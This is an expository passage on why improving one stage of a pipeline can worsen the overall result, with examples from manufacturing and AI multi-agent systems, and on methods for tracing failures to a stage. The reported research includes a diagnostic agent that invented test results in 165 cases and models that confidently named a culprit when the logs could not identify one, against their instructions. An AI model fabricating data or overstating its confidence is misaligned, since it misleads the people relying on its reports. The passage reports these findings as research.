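Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic system of the kind a self-driving car might use. An upstream model uses pictures from two side-by-side cameras to estimate each point's *disparity*, the shift in its position between the two pictures. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same error in disparity matters much more for distant objects. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and overestimating it by 1 puts the object about 0.2 metres too close. The same mistake puts an object 40 metres away about 3.6 metres too close.

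The old upstream model was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new model was better on the official measure, disparity error, with an average of 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers then retrained two types of detector, P-RCNN and F-PTNET, on each model's output. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false alarms. The last column shows the scores with perfect disparities.

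| | Old model | New model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both detectors. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but less accurate beyond that (1.20 against about 1.11), and most cars were fairly far away. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to upstream error, since the official measure gave weight to accuracy at distances where it did little to help detect cars.

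That cannot explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Yet P-RCNN lost almost seven points. F-PTNET held steady on this measure but lost about two points when the researchers scored positions as seen from above. Both detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier distant ones had made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To check, they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. With this training, the upgrade raised P-RCNN from 30.5 to 34.2 and F-PTNET from 44.1 to 46.1. P-RCNN's new score only matched what it had reached with the old model and the original training.

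With perfect disparities, every score rose by about 20 points or more, so better upstream work could improve this system's results a great deal. But this upgrade reduced the average error by about 5 per cent while moving some of the error to distances where it did more damage.

### Upgrades to language models

Many pipeline builders now depend on language models they do not control, and a new model version can break a working pipeline much as the repaired planer did. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares how well successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met various requirements. Most updates made little difference or brought improvement, but 22.9 per cent of cases got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A later stage that relied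 on such behaviour would lose it without warning.

Replacing a model can also break an application in cruder ways. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines open-source applications that had to change models, often because the provider had shut the old one down. Some replacements rejected settings that the old model had accepted. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations the application failed silently, and one program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Builders can usually repair this kind of damage, but it can take time. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model version and later reduced this to a couple of weeks.

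There is much less evidence of lasting harm. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, collected 348 studies of decision-making components in AI agents and looked closely at 94 comparisons and diagnostic results. Only 33 of these compared results on the complete task, and only nine of those came with documentation that the system kept responding to the component's decisions in the same way. In two of the nine, the component's score and the final result moved in opposite directions. Zhang and Chang chose the comparisons for their relevance, so two in nine is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

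SchemaRouter selects data fields for a language model to use. A stricter setting raised its field-selection score from 0.59 to 0.75 but lowered the accuracy of the answers from 0.71 to 0.56. The score penalises unnecessary fields as well as missing ones. An extra field probably does little harm to the answer, whereas a missing one can make the question impossible to answer, so the two stages' measures seem to reward different things.

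### A pipeline of the best parts

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to build a good diagnostic pipeline by choosing the best model for each stage. They used the records of 2,400 hospital patients with one of four abdominal conditions. One agent ordered tests, a second classified the laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers scored eight models on each task using half the cases, then chose GPT-4o for ordering tests, GPT-4.1 for reading values and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis.

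On the other half of the cases, this system made the right diagnosis 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best of 25 other multi-agent systems. That gap somewhat overstates the best system's advantage, because the researchers chose it by its score on the same cases. But the system built from winners also scored lower than 23 of the 25, and lower than seven of the eight models working alone. The best system used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two jobs and GPT-4o for diagnosis.

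Bedi and colleagues attribute the loss to incompatible ways of communicating, but the way test ordering was scored may explain part of it more simply. The score was the share of recommended types of test that the agent covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered, so it favored agents that ordered few tests. Across all the systems, this score had essentially no correlation with correct diagnosis. In the pipeline that combined the winners from each stage, the first agent stopped without essential information in 84 of 1,190 cases, compared with 23 for the best system. The diagnosing agent invented test results in 165 cases, compared with 5 for the best system.

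Another weakness of the selection was that each model had earned its scores while doing all three jobs itself, so Gemini's diagnosis score reflected how well it worked with information it had gathered. The researchers did not swap one agent at a time, so it is unclear which choice caused the harm.

*OptimAI* (2025) does include such swaps, in a system that solves optimisation problems described in ordinary language. One model plans and another fills the remaining roles. When a single model did everything, Llama 3.3 70B solved 59 per cent of the problems and Gemma 2 27B solved 54 per cent. When Gemma planned and Llama filled the other roles, the system solved 77 per cent. Replacing Gemma with Llama, the better model on its own, would therefore have lowered the result by 18 points. The experiment did not score the plans themselves, so it cannot rule out that Gemma is simply better at planning.

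Giving one stage more information can also make the final result worse. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested pipelines for mathematics problems in which each later stage saw only the previous stage's message. In one pipeline, a middle stage reduced its message to a list of quantities and the question. Showing the original problem to that stage lowered the final accuracy of all seven models tested, by 0.5 to 7 points. Showing it to the next stage instead worked better for all seven. On a second set of problems, giving the middle stage the original problem hurt only three of the seven models. The researchers did not measure whether the list itself had improved.

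*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) gives examples in which later stages produced acceptable responses from a planner's flawed text. Yoon and Kim argue that these stages rely on superficial cues in the flawed text, which a cleaner version would remove. This could explain why improving one stage worsens the final output in some pipelines.

### Longer training, worse models

Language model training is itself a production chain, and it provides the closest match to Wu and colleagues' definition. Developers first pre-train a model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, for example to follow instructions. More pre-training is supposed to give fine-tuning a better model to start from. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, pre-trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion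 tokens (words or pieces of words). After instruction tuning, the version with more pre-training was over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. Each version was fine-tuned separately, so the decline did not come from a later stage failing to adapt to a new input. The researchers attribute it to the model's parameters becoming more sensitive to any change, including those made by fine-tuning.

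Developers may also use a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a perfectly accurate reward model that produced slower learning than less accurate ones, because its scores varied too little between answers to guide training. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this variation, which the next stage also depends on.

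### When better parts do help

Most upgrades still help. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) took six pipelines for programming, question answering and mathematics, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B, and replaced one agent's model at a time with each of five others. Of the 100 upgrades, 89 raised the final score, 3 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it by at most 1.4 points. All eight losses occurred at agents that combine several candidate answers into one. Four of these losses amounted to one or two answers out of 430, well within the range of chance. Upgrading a randomly chosen agent raised the score by about 4 to 9 points on average, depending on the new model.

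Choosing the best model for each stage can also work perfectly. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, tested a two-stage pipeline that finds a question in a long table and then answers it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but made mistakes in answering, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly but often picked the wrong question. With Claude finding the question and Gemini answering it, the pipeline got everything right. Here the first stage only has to copy out a question, and a correct copy is equally good for any model that answers it. By contrast, a list of medical tests can look efficient but lack a scan that the diagnosing agent needs.

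Chen, Davis and colleagues state two conditions under which picking the best model for each stage produces the best system. The ranking of models for a stage must not depend on which models handle the other stages, and improving one stage must not make another perform worse. They acknowledge that real systems do not always meet them. The first condition appears not to hold in the OptimAI results, where DeepSeek-R1 14B was a better planner than Llama when Llama filled the other roles (68 per cent to 59) but a worse one when Gemma filled them (41 per cent to 54).

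The effect of improving a stage also depends on what its score measures. *Optimas* (2025) calls a local score *aligned* if it ranks any two outputs of a stage in the same order as their average final results. Raising an aligned score improves the expected final result, as long as the later stages stay the same. But checking alignment requires running the later stages on both outputs, and a stage under causal opacity cannot see what happens in those stages.

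Even a well-chosen improvement to one stage can fail to improve the final result if the next stage cannot use it. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, better document searches did not change the quality of the answers, apparently because the small model that wrote them was the bottleneck. *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that retrieving more passages found more of the relevant ones but made a standard Llama model less accurate on one set of questions. A version retrained to handle long, cluttered input could use the extra passages.

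Training the stages separately can miss much of the possible gain even when it does no harm. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had two agents work together to find paths across a grid. The pair succeeded 10 per cent of the time before training, 16 per cent after each agent trained alone, and 96 per cent after they trained together.

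## Tracing a bad result to the stage that caused it

A manager who wants to improve a chain has to decide which stage to change, and often has only a bad final product to go on. Suppose the sawmill's boards are $u_1$ tenths of a millimetre too thick, and the joiner's varnish adds $u_2$ tenths more than it should. An inspector measures only the finished drawer front and finds that it is two tenths too thick:

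$$u_1 + u_2 = 2.$$

The sawmill may have caused the whole error, so that the offsets $(u_1, u_2)$ are (2, 0), or the joiner may have (0, 2), or each may have caused half (1, 1). Very thick boards and too little varnish (5, −3) would also fit. A better gauge doesn't help, and neither does measuring a thousand fronts if the offsets stay the same. But one measurement of the boards as they leave the sawmill gives $u_1$, and subtracting it from the total error gives $u_2$.

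### When measurements can separate the faults

Manufacturing engineers generalise this example with a linear model that they call *stream of variation*. Let $x_k$ be the list of errors in the product's dimensions after stage $k$, and $u_k$ the faults in that stage's own equipment. Then

$$x_k = A_k x_{k-1} + B_k u_k,$$

where $A_k$ describes what the stage does to the errors it receives and $B_k$ how its own faults show up in the product. $A_k$ does the same job as the magnifying factor $L_k$ in the earlier error limits, but it also keeps track of direction. If the raw material is perfect, three stages give

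$$x_3 = A_3A_2B_1u_1 + A_3B_2u_2 + B_3u_3.$$

Stacking all the measurements, wherever in the chain somebody takes them, into one list $y$ and all the faults into one list $u$ gives

$$y = \Gamma u + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. Each column of the matrix $\Gamma$ is the pattern that one fault leaves in the measurements. For the drawer front, the matrices without and with the extra measurement at the sawmill are

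$$\Gamma_{\text{end only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two columns are identical when engineers use only the end measurement, so the two faults leave the same pattern, but the columns differ when they use both measurements. In general, engineers can recover every fault separately only if no column of $\Gamma$ is a sum of multiples of the others, a condition called *full column rank*. If it fails, some combination of faults $v$ has effects that cancel in every measurement, so $u$ and $u + v$ produce the same measurements. In the example, $v$ is (1, −1). The condition requires at least as many measurements as faults, but even many measurements do not guarantee it.

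In 2002 Yu Ding, Jianjun Shi and Dariusz Ceglarek used this kind of model in *Diagnosability Analysis of Multi-Station Manufacturing Processes* to work out when product measurements can identify faults on an assembly line. A typical fault is a misplaced locating pin, and a simplified case shows why it can be hard to trace. Two pins hold a left and a right metal panel in place while a robot welds them together. If the left pin is $u_1$ millimetres too far to the right and the right pin is $u_2$ millimetres too far to the right, the welded pair is $u_2 - u_1$ millimetres too wide. The next station picks up the pair by a hole in the left panel, which puts that panel in the correct position and shifts the whole error to the right panel. From then on, every measurement depends only on $u_2 - u_1$, so even fifty sensors at the end of the line could not show which pin had moved. One sensor at the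 welding station could, if it measured each panel against a fixed point on the floor.

The end-of-line data still narrow the search to the welding station, though not to the pin. Other faults leave no pattern in the data. If the joiner planes every board to the right thickness, the sawmill's thickness errors don't affect any later measurement, so they are untraceable but also harmless to the drawer.

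Data from many items can show a factory which stage is erratic, even when the factory can't explain a single bad item. Suppose three faults affect two measurements, with $y_1 = u_1 + u_3$ and $y_2 = u_2 + u_3$. Two measurements of one item are not enough to determine all three faults. But if the faults vary independently from item to item, $y_1$ and $y_2$ move together only because of $u_3$, so their covariance equals the variance of $u_3$. Subtracting that variance and any known measurement noise variance from the variances of $y_1$ and $y_2$ gives the variances of $u_1$ and $u_2$.

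Investigators can also make up for missing information with an assumption. If both measurements in this example read 2, the cause may be $u_3$ alone or $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. An engineer who assumes that only one thing went wrong will blame $u_3$, but the data don't rule out $u_1$ and $u_2$.

Even full column rank may not be enough to tell faults apart in practice. If $y_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $y_2 = u_1 + 1.1u_2$, the two faults produce only slightly different patterns, and $u_2 = 10(y_2 - y_1)$. A measurement error of 0.1 in $y_2$ then shifts the estimate of $u_2$ by 1.

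### People who see different parts of the chain

People in an office or a design department usually have no known $\Gamma$, so they have to infer what causes what from the part of the chain they see. Madison Singell's *A Theory of Causal Explanations in Organizations* argues that the division of labour can lead colleagues to different explanations of the same failure, some of them wrong.

In Singell's example, a computer maker chooses a large screen for a new portable computer. That choice limits the battery and the processor, and the computer sells badly. The product manager saw the design choices being made and correctly traces the poor sales to the screen. The sales manager mostly sees customers rejecting a slow computer, and concludes that the slow processor caused both the poor sales and the other poor design choices. The sales department then asks for a faster processor, which the product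 team cannot easily provide while keeping the large screen.

Singell's *Caught in the Middle of Causality* explains the mechanism with a failing start-up, where repeated reorganisations cause inefficient workflows, which cause poor performance. A manager responsible for performance often sees the bad workflows but seldom the reorganisations behind them. Singell assumes people reason that a cause can occur without its effect, as clouds can without rain, but that an effect cannot occur without its cause. Because the manager keeps seeing bad workflows without seeing any reorganisation, the manager concludes that reorganisations cannot be the cause. An engineer who has just been moved to another team sees the reorganisations and gets the order right. Events in the middle of a chain tend to look like root causes because more people can see them than can see events at the ends.

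If one event in the middle causes two others, everybody sees the root cause and their accounts agree. People are misled when the root cause lies at the edge, as it does in a straight chain or when two separate causes produce one effect. Strong dependence between the parts makes this worse, because a customer's complaint then reflects several linked decisions.

A production chain with an early fault is the straight chain Singell warns about. A fitter who sees loose joints every month and never sees a kiln will probably blame the joiner. But Singell's argument uses a formal model and illustrative examples, with no data from real firms. It also assumes that employees treat what they observe as everything that happened, but a sales manager who knows the design choices were made elsewhere could ask about them before settling on an explanation.

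### Naming the agent and the step

Pipelines of AI agents seem easier to investigate because software can record every message. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read such a record and find the mistake. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed attempts at questions that require work such as browsing the web and reading files. In 126 of these, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose logs have up to 130 steps.

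The benchmark asks for the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps proceed correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ makes the run succeed}\}.$$

Three experts divided the logs among themselves and recorded the responsible agent, the step and the reason. They marked the labels they were unsure of, about 15 to 30 per cent, and discussed them until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total. The labels are careful judgements about what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but nobody confirmed them by doing so and running the system again.

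Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o, then a leading model, find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent responsible, and was correct 53.5 per cent of the time on average. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was correct only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

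Methods from 2026 do much better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two kinds of log. Each figure in the 2025 row is the highest score among the three methods when the model was not given the right answer to the original question.

| | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
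| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | – | 33.3 | – | 45.4 |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and works back through the steps that contributed information to it. A language model marks which steps introduce an error, pass it on or correct it. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspect steps and assesses whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues had, so a better model cannot explain their higher scores. When they removed the part that follows errors from step to step, accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault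 in the hand-built logs fell from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent.

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal activity as the model reads the log.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its method also maps which steps use the output of which others. Across all 184 logs combined, it identified the right agent 72.3 per cent of the time and the right step 52.7 per cent. Liao and colleagues' results, weighted the same way, are about 69 and 45 per cent. Deng and colleagues used a newer model, GLM-5.2, but with that model the three methods from 2025 found the right step at most 31.5 per cent of the time.

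The mapping is useful in one of the logs, where the task was to count the films that appeared on both of two top-ten lists. A browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another agent left the film *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison at step 16, and the system answered five instead of six at step 19. Tracing the wrong count to step 16 requires comparing that step with the table from step 12.

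Even the best method picks the wrong step in nearly half of cases. The results are more reliable when totaled over many failures. Although all three 2025 methods were often wrong about individual runs, they correctly identified the browsing agent as responsible for most failures in the hand-built system. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

### Two right answers, or none

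Some of the disagreement between a method and the labels comes from how blame is defined. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures, but their rule takes the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and another whose job is to check facts misses it two steps later, they blame the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under Who&When's rule, the blame would normally fall on the first agent, whose mistake came earlier. Both answers are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs.

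Other failures are hard to trace because the log leaves out necessary evidence. The Who&When dataset records what the agents wrote but not the full instructions and context they received. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21 per cent of its failures to their source using its logs. In their own benchmark, an AI investigator with full records identified the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent.

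*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) constructs failures as ambiguous as the reading of +2. In its simulated workflows, a system has to update a record, such as a customer's order. One of nine components picks a reference to the wrong record, and nothing looks wrong until a later component follows the reference and changes that record. The traces come in pairs that differ only in which component picked the wrong reference.

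With complete traces, the five tested models found the faulty step in 34 to 97 per cent of cases. When Zhu and Pu hid which reference each component had picked, the two traces in a pair became identical. All five models' accuracy fell to zero, and they nearly always chose the step where the wrong reference took effect. With logs limited to the generic fields of two common monitoring formats, models detected failed runs almost perfectly but found the origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

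When two different origins leave identical logs, the evidence is insufficient to name a culprit, and the instructions told the models to say so. In a version with hardly any detail, no model named one. When added detail still did not distinguish the two origins, Claude Opus 5 named a culprit in 12.5 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Asking the models to rule out other origins before answering cut Claude's rate to zero and GPT-5.5's by roughly half or more, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. An AI investigator's confidence in naming a culprit is therefore poor evidence that the log is enough to identify one.

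The high scores with complete records also depend on the faults being simple and artificial. On 218 real failures from TraceElephant, the same five models found the decisive step in only 10 to 24 per cent of cases.

### Planted errors

Labelling natural failures is slow, so researchers also create failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, adds an instruction that causes a mistake at a known step of a run, then lets the run continue. Scores on these runs are much higher. Deng and colleagues' method identified the faulty step in 80.3 per cent of 300 text-based runs. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4 per cent after training on other runs from the same benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

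Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that some of these planted errors are easy to spot without understanding the failure. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately. In runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games, the classifier found the faulty step every time from the agent's written reasoning, while GPT-4.1, given the entire runs, found it 59 per cent of the time. In runs from another agent system, the classifier identified the faulty step 95 per cent of the time.

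ALFAgent's runs contained an even more obvious clue to the error's location. The agent's reasoning stopped after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so the last step with any reasoning was almost always the one with the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

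On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural failures, a word-based classifier of the same kind found 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. The natural failures mostly came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the contrast. Xu and Gao did not test the methods of Deng or Jin and their colleagues, so it is unclear how far these rely on such giveaways. Jin's method is more likely to, because it was trained on the planted errors. The results on natural failures, where both methods find the step roughly half the time or less, are a safer guide to how they would work in a real pipeline.

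### Is the planner to blame?

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures in a three-stage AI pipeline start with the planner. The planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing it, and a critic could change the executor's answer. The study ran GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different orders on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and school-exam subjects. If most failures in AI pipelines generally began at the same stage, developers would know where to look without examining each case.

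Barrak assigns blame for a wrong final answer by working backwards through the stages. If the executor was right, the critic is to blame. If the executor was wrong but the planner was right, the executor is to blame. If all three were wrong, the planner is to blame.

The planner's share of the blame under this rule depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20 per cent of questions. If they answer independently, the executor is right in 80 per cent of the cases where the critic is wrong, so the critic takes 80 per cent of the blame and the planner only 4 per cent. If all three fail on the same difficult questions, the planner takes all of it, even if the others ignored its proposal. The rule shows where a wrong answer first appeared, but not whether a right proposal would have led to a right result.

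The published figures give the planners' error rates but not the share of failures they caused. Gemini's first answer was wrong on 1 per cent of programming questions and 15 per cent of logic questions, while GPT-4o's was wrong on 11 per cent of programming questions and 40 per cent of exam questions. Executors and critics changed right answers to wrong ones at rates of only 0.25 to 1.9 per cent, so most wrong final answers probably started out wrong.

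Better evidence comes from two pipelines that used the same three models in opposite orders, with Claude in the middle. With Gemini as planner and GPT-4o as critic, the pipeline got 92.4 per cent of the exam questions right, compared with 90.9 per cent the other way round. On logic questions the scores were 83.8 and 80.6 per cent, and on programming they were equal. Putting the strongest model first helped, but much less than the gap between the models' first answers would suggest, because a strong critic could repair much of a weak planner's work. These planners only had to choose an answer, and a planner that divides a large project into tasks could do damage that is much harder to repair.

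### When each stage has its own owner

Tracing a fault also affects how hard people try to avoid one. In the cases so far, the people running the stages have mostly wanted a good result but not known how to get it. If separate firms own the stages, each firm also has to decide how much care is worth paying for.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Several people each choose an effort $a_i$ at a private cost $c_i(a_i)$. Everyone can see the value $y$ of the joint output, but nobody can see the separate efforts. A contract can therefore only give each person a share $s_i(y)$, and the shares have to add up to $y$. Person $i$ keeps working until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to that person's own share:

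$$s_i'(y)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = c_i'(a_i).$$

The team does best when each person adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the full gain from it, $\partial y / \partial a_i$. That requires $s_i'(y) = 1$ for everybody, so that each person receives all of any extra value. But the shares add up to $y$, so their slopes add up to 1, and two or more people cannot all have a slope of 1. Therefore no rule that divides exactly the value produced leads everyone to make the efficient effort.

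Suppose the sawmill, joiner and fitter each choose an effort $a_i$, which adds $a_i$ thousand pounds to the value of a kitchen and costs them $a_i^2/2$ thousand pounds. Their total gain after costs is highest, at £1,500, when each chooses an effort of 1. If they split the kitchen's value equally, each receives only a third of the value their extra effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/3 and the total gain falls to about £830.

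Holmström's solution is to have an outsider keep the money when the team falls short. A contractor could pay each firm 1 if the kitchen is worth at least 3, and nothing otherwise. Each firm then prefers to spend 0.5 on full effort if it expects the others to do the same. The contractor doesn't need to trace who caused a shortfall, but the scheme can easily fail. If the sawmill expects the other two firms to do nothing, it will do nothing as well, since reaching 3 alone would cost it 4.5. A careful sawmill can also lose its whole payment because the fitter accidentally dropped a drawer.

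If the contractor can measure each firm's contribution, it can solve the problem by paying each firm exactly $a_i$. Each firm then receives the full value of its own effort, and the payments add up to $y$. In the thickness example, the joiner could also use the sawmill measurement that separated $u_1$ from $u_2$ to pay for good boards.

In everyday business, *traceability* often means only that a part can be traced to its supplier. A batch number shows which sawmill supplied a board, but not whether the board was damp. Suppose another day in the kiln costs the sawmill £2 per drawer and cuts the chance of a loose drawer from 6 to 1 per cent, and a loose drawer costs £60 to replace. The extra day saves £3 per drawer on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worthwhile for the chain. If the sawmill pays only when somebody traces the failure to its boards, which happens with probability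 $p$, the extra day saves it $3p$ pounds on average, and it will dry the boards for longer only if $p$ is above two-thirds. Charging the sawmill for failures it did not cause would raise its costs but give it no more reason to dry the boards for longer, because those charges would be the same either way.

Nirjhor and Nakamaru (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional division of labour*, ask whom a supervisor should punish when a one-way chain breaks down. In their model, each stage receives a benefit $b$ from the stage before. A cooperator spends $x$ on its part of the task and passes it on, while a defector keeps the benefit and stops the work. An unfinished task costs everyone $g$. For a stage in the middle of a simple chain, the payoffs are:

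| | All others cooperate | An earlier stage defects | A later stage defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $b - x$ | $-g$ | $b - x - g$ |
| Defect | $b - g$ | $-g$ | $b - g$ |

Whenever the stage receives the benefit $b$, it receives the same amount whether or not it does the work, so paying more for the handoff does not encourage cooperation. Doing the work is worthwhile only if its cost $x$ is less than the breakdown's cost $g$ and the later stages are likely to do their own work, because if any of them defects, the stage gains nothing from spending $x$.

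In their earlier work on simple chains, Nirjhor and Nakamaru compared punishing the defector with punishing the first stage whenever anyone defects. Both supported cooperation better than no punishment. Only punishing the defector could establish cooperation when cooperators were rare. But when the supervisor could rarely identify the defector, punishing the first stage worked better, since it only required knowing that somebody had defected.

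This resembles a building contract in which the main contractor answers for every subcontractor. Such contracts are attractive partly because the contractor can choose careful partners, but the model's players meet at random and have no such choice. Defectors in the model also stop the work, so the supervisor knows at once that something is wrong. But a sawmill that ships damp boards keeps the chain running, and the problem may not show until the following winter.

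## When every stage learns from the same final result

A chain can improve without tracing its faults. Each stage could try a change and keep it if the final result gets better. This kind of trial and error worked in the wheel experiments, even for people who did not understand the wheel, but in those experiments one person set all four weights. In a production chain, several stages may change their methods at once, and the result they all share depends on every stage. Organisation researchers call this *coupled learning*.

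### Two methods that only work together

The sawmill could dry its boards for longer than usual, and the joiner could switch to a new glue. Suppose the new glue holds only in very dry wood, while very dry wood soaks up the old glue and leaves weak joints. The chain then earns these amounts, in pounds per drawer:

| | Old glue | New glue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | 5 | 2 |
| Extra-dry boards | 2 | 8 |

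Both firms see what each finished drawer earned, but neither sees what the other did. Each uses its new method on one drawer in ten, chosen at random. Out of 1,000 drawers, about 810 combine the two old methods, 180 mix old and new, and only 10 combine the two new ones. The sawmill used extra-dry boards for 100 drawers, and 90 of those got the old glue. The averages it sees are therefore

$$\text{new: } 0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.6, \qquad \text{old: } 0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 4.7.$$

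The joiner sees the same averages. Both firms respond by using the new method less, so they both use it on the same drawer even less often, which makes it look even worse. They end up earning £5 a drawer when they could have earned £8.

Longer records would not help, because 2.6 and 4.7 are accurate averages and more data would only make both firms surer of them. The averages depend on how often the other firm uses its new method. If it does so a share $p$ of the time, a firm's own new method earns $2 + 6p$ on average and its old one earns $5 - 3p$, so the new one looks better only when $p$ is above one third. Two cautious firms that experiment only now and then stay below that share and miss the better combination, which they would find if they chose their methods by tossing coins.

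Machine-learning researchers call this trap *relative overgeneralization*. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that learners underestimate an action because it earns a low reward whenever their partners fail to match it. Learners can fall into this trap even when everybody's choices are recorded. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a similar game in which a shared evaluator can represent the reward for every combination of actions. The learners still favour a safe, inferior action, because each action's score is averaged over what the partner currently does.

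### Changing at the same time

When two firms change their methods at the same time, each can misjudge its own change, even if the methods do not interact. If the sawmill's change adds £3 to a drawer's value and the joiner's reduces it by £4, the value falls by £1 and both firms go back to their old methods, so the sawmill drops a good change. If the joiner's change had reduced the value by only £2, both firms would have kept their changes, including the joiner's bad one.

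The more stages there are, the less each one can learn about its own effect from the final result. Suppose each stage's change is as likely to help as to harm, and the effects are independent and follow the same bell curve. With two stages, the final result moves in the same direction as a given stage's contribution 75 per cent of the time. With ten stages, it does so only about 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

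Lounamaa and March (1987) built an early model of this problem in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*. Their team has two members, who each revise their beliefs about the other from experience, and a coordinator, who keeps adjusting a control that affects how closely the members' work is coordinated. Learning improved the team's performance a good deal, but it often went wrong when the members and the coordinator all learned at once. Members' biases about who had caused what and mistakes in reading the results did further damage. Lounamaa and March suggest learning more slowly, making fewer changes at once, and adjusting the size of the changes.

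A year later Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, explained why slowness might help. Organisations often make a stream of small changes, each of which alters the situation before anyone has seen enough results to understand the previous one. The likely result is random drift. In one passage they recommend reducing the size or frequency of changes so that people can understand the results, but in another they recommend large changes over small ones.

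Levitt and March also describe *superstitious learning*, in which people feel sure they have learned what works but have the causes wrong. When an organisation succeeds whatever it does, it becomes attached to the routines it happened to be using. This can easily happen when every stage learns from the same final result. If drawers sell well because the joiner is excellent, the sawmill sees the same sales it would see if its boards were excellent, and may become just as attached to its kiln settings.

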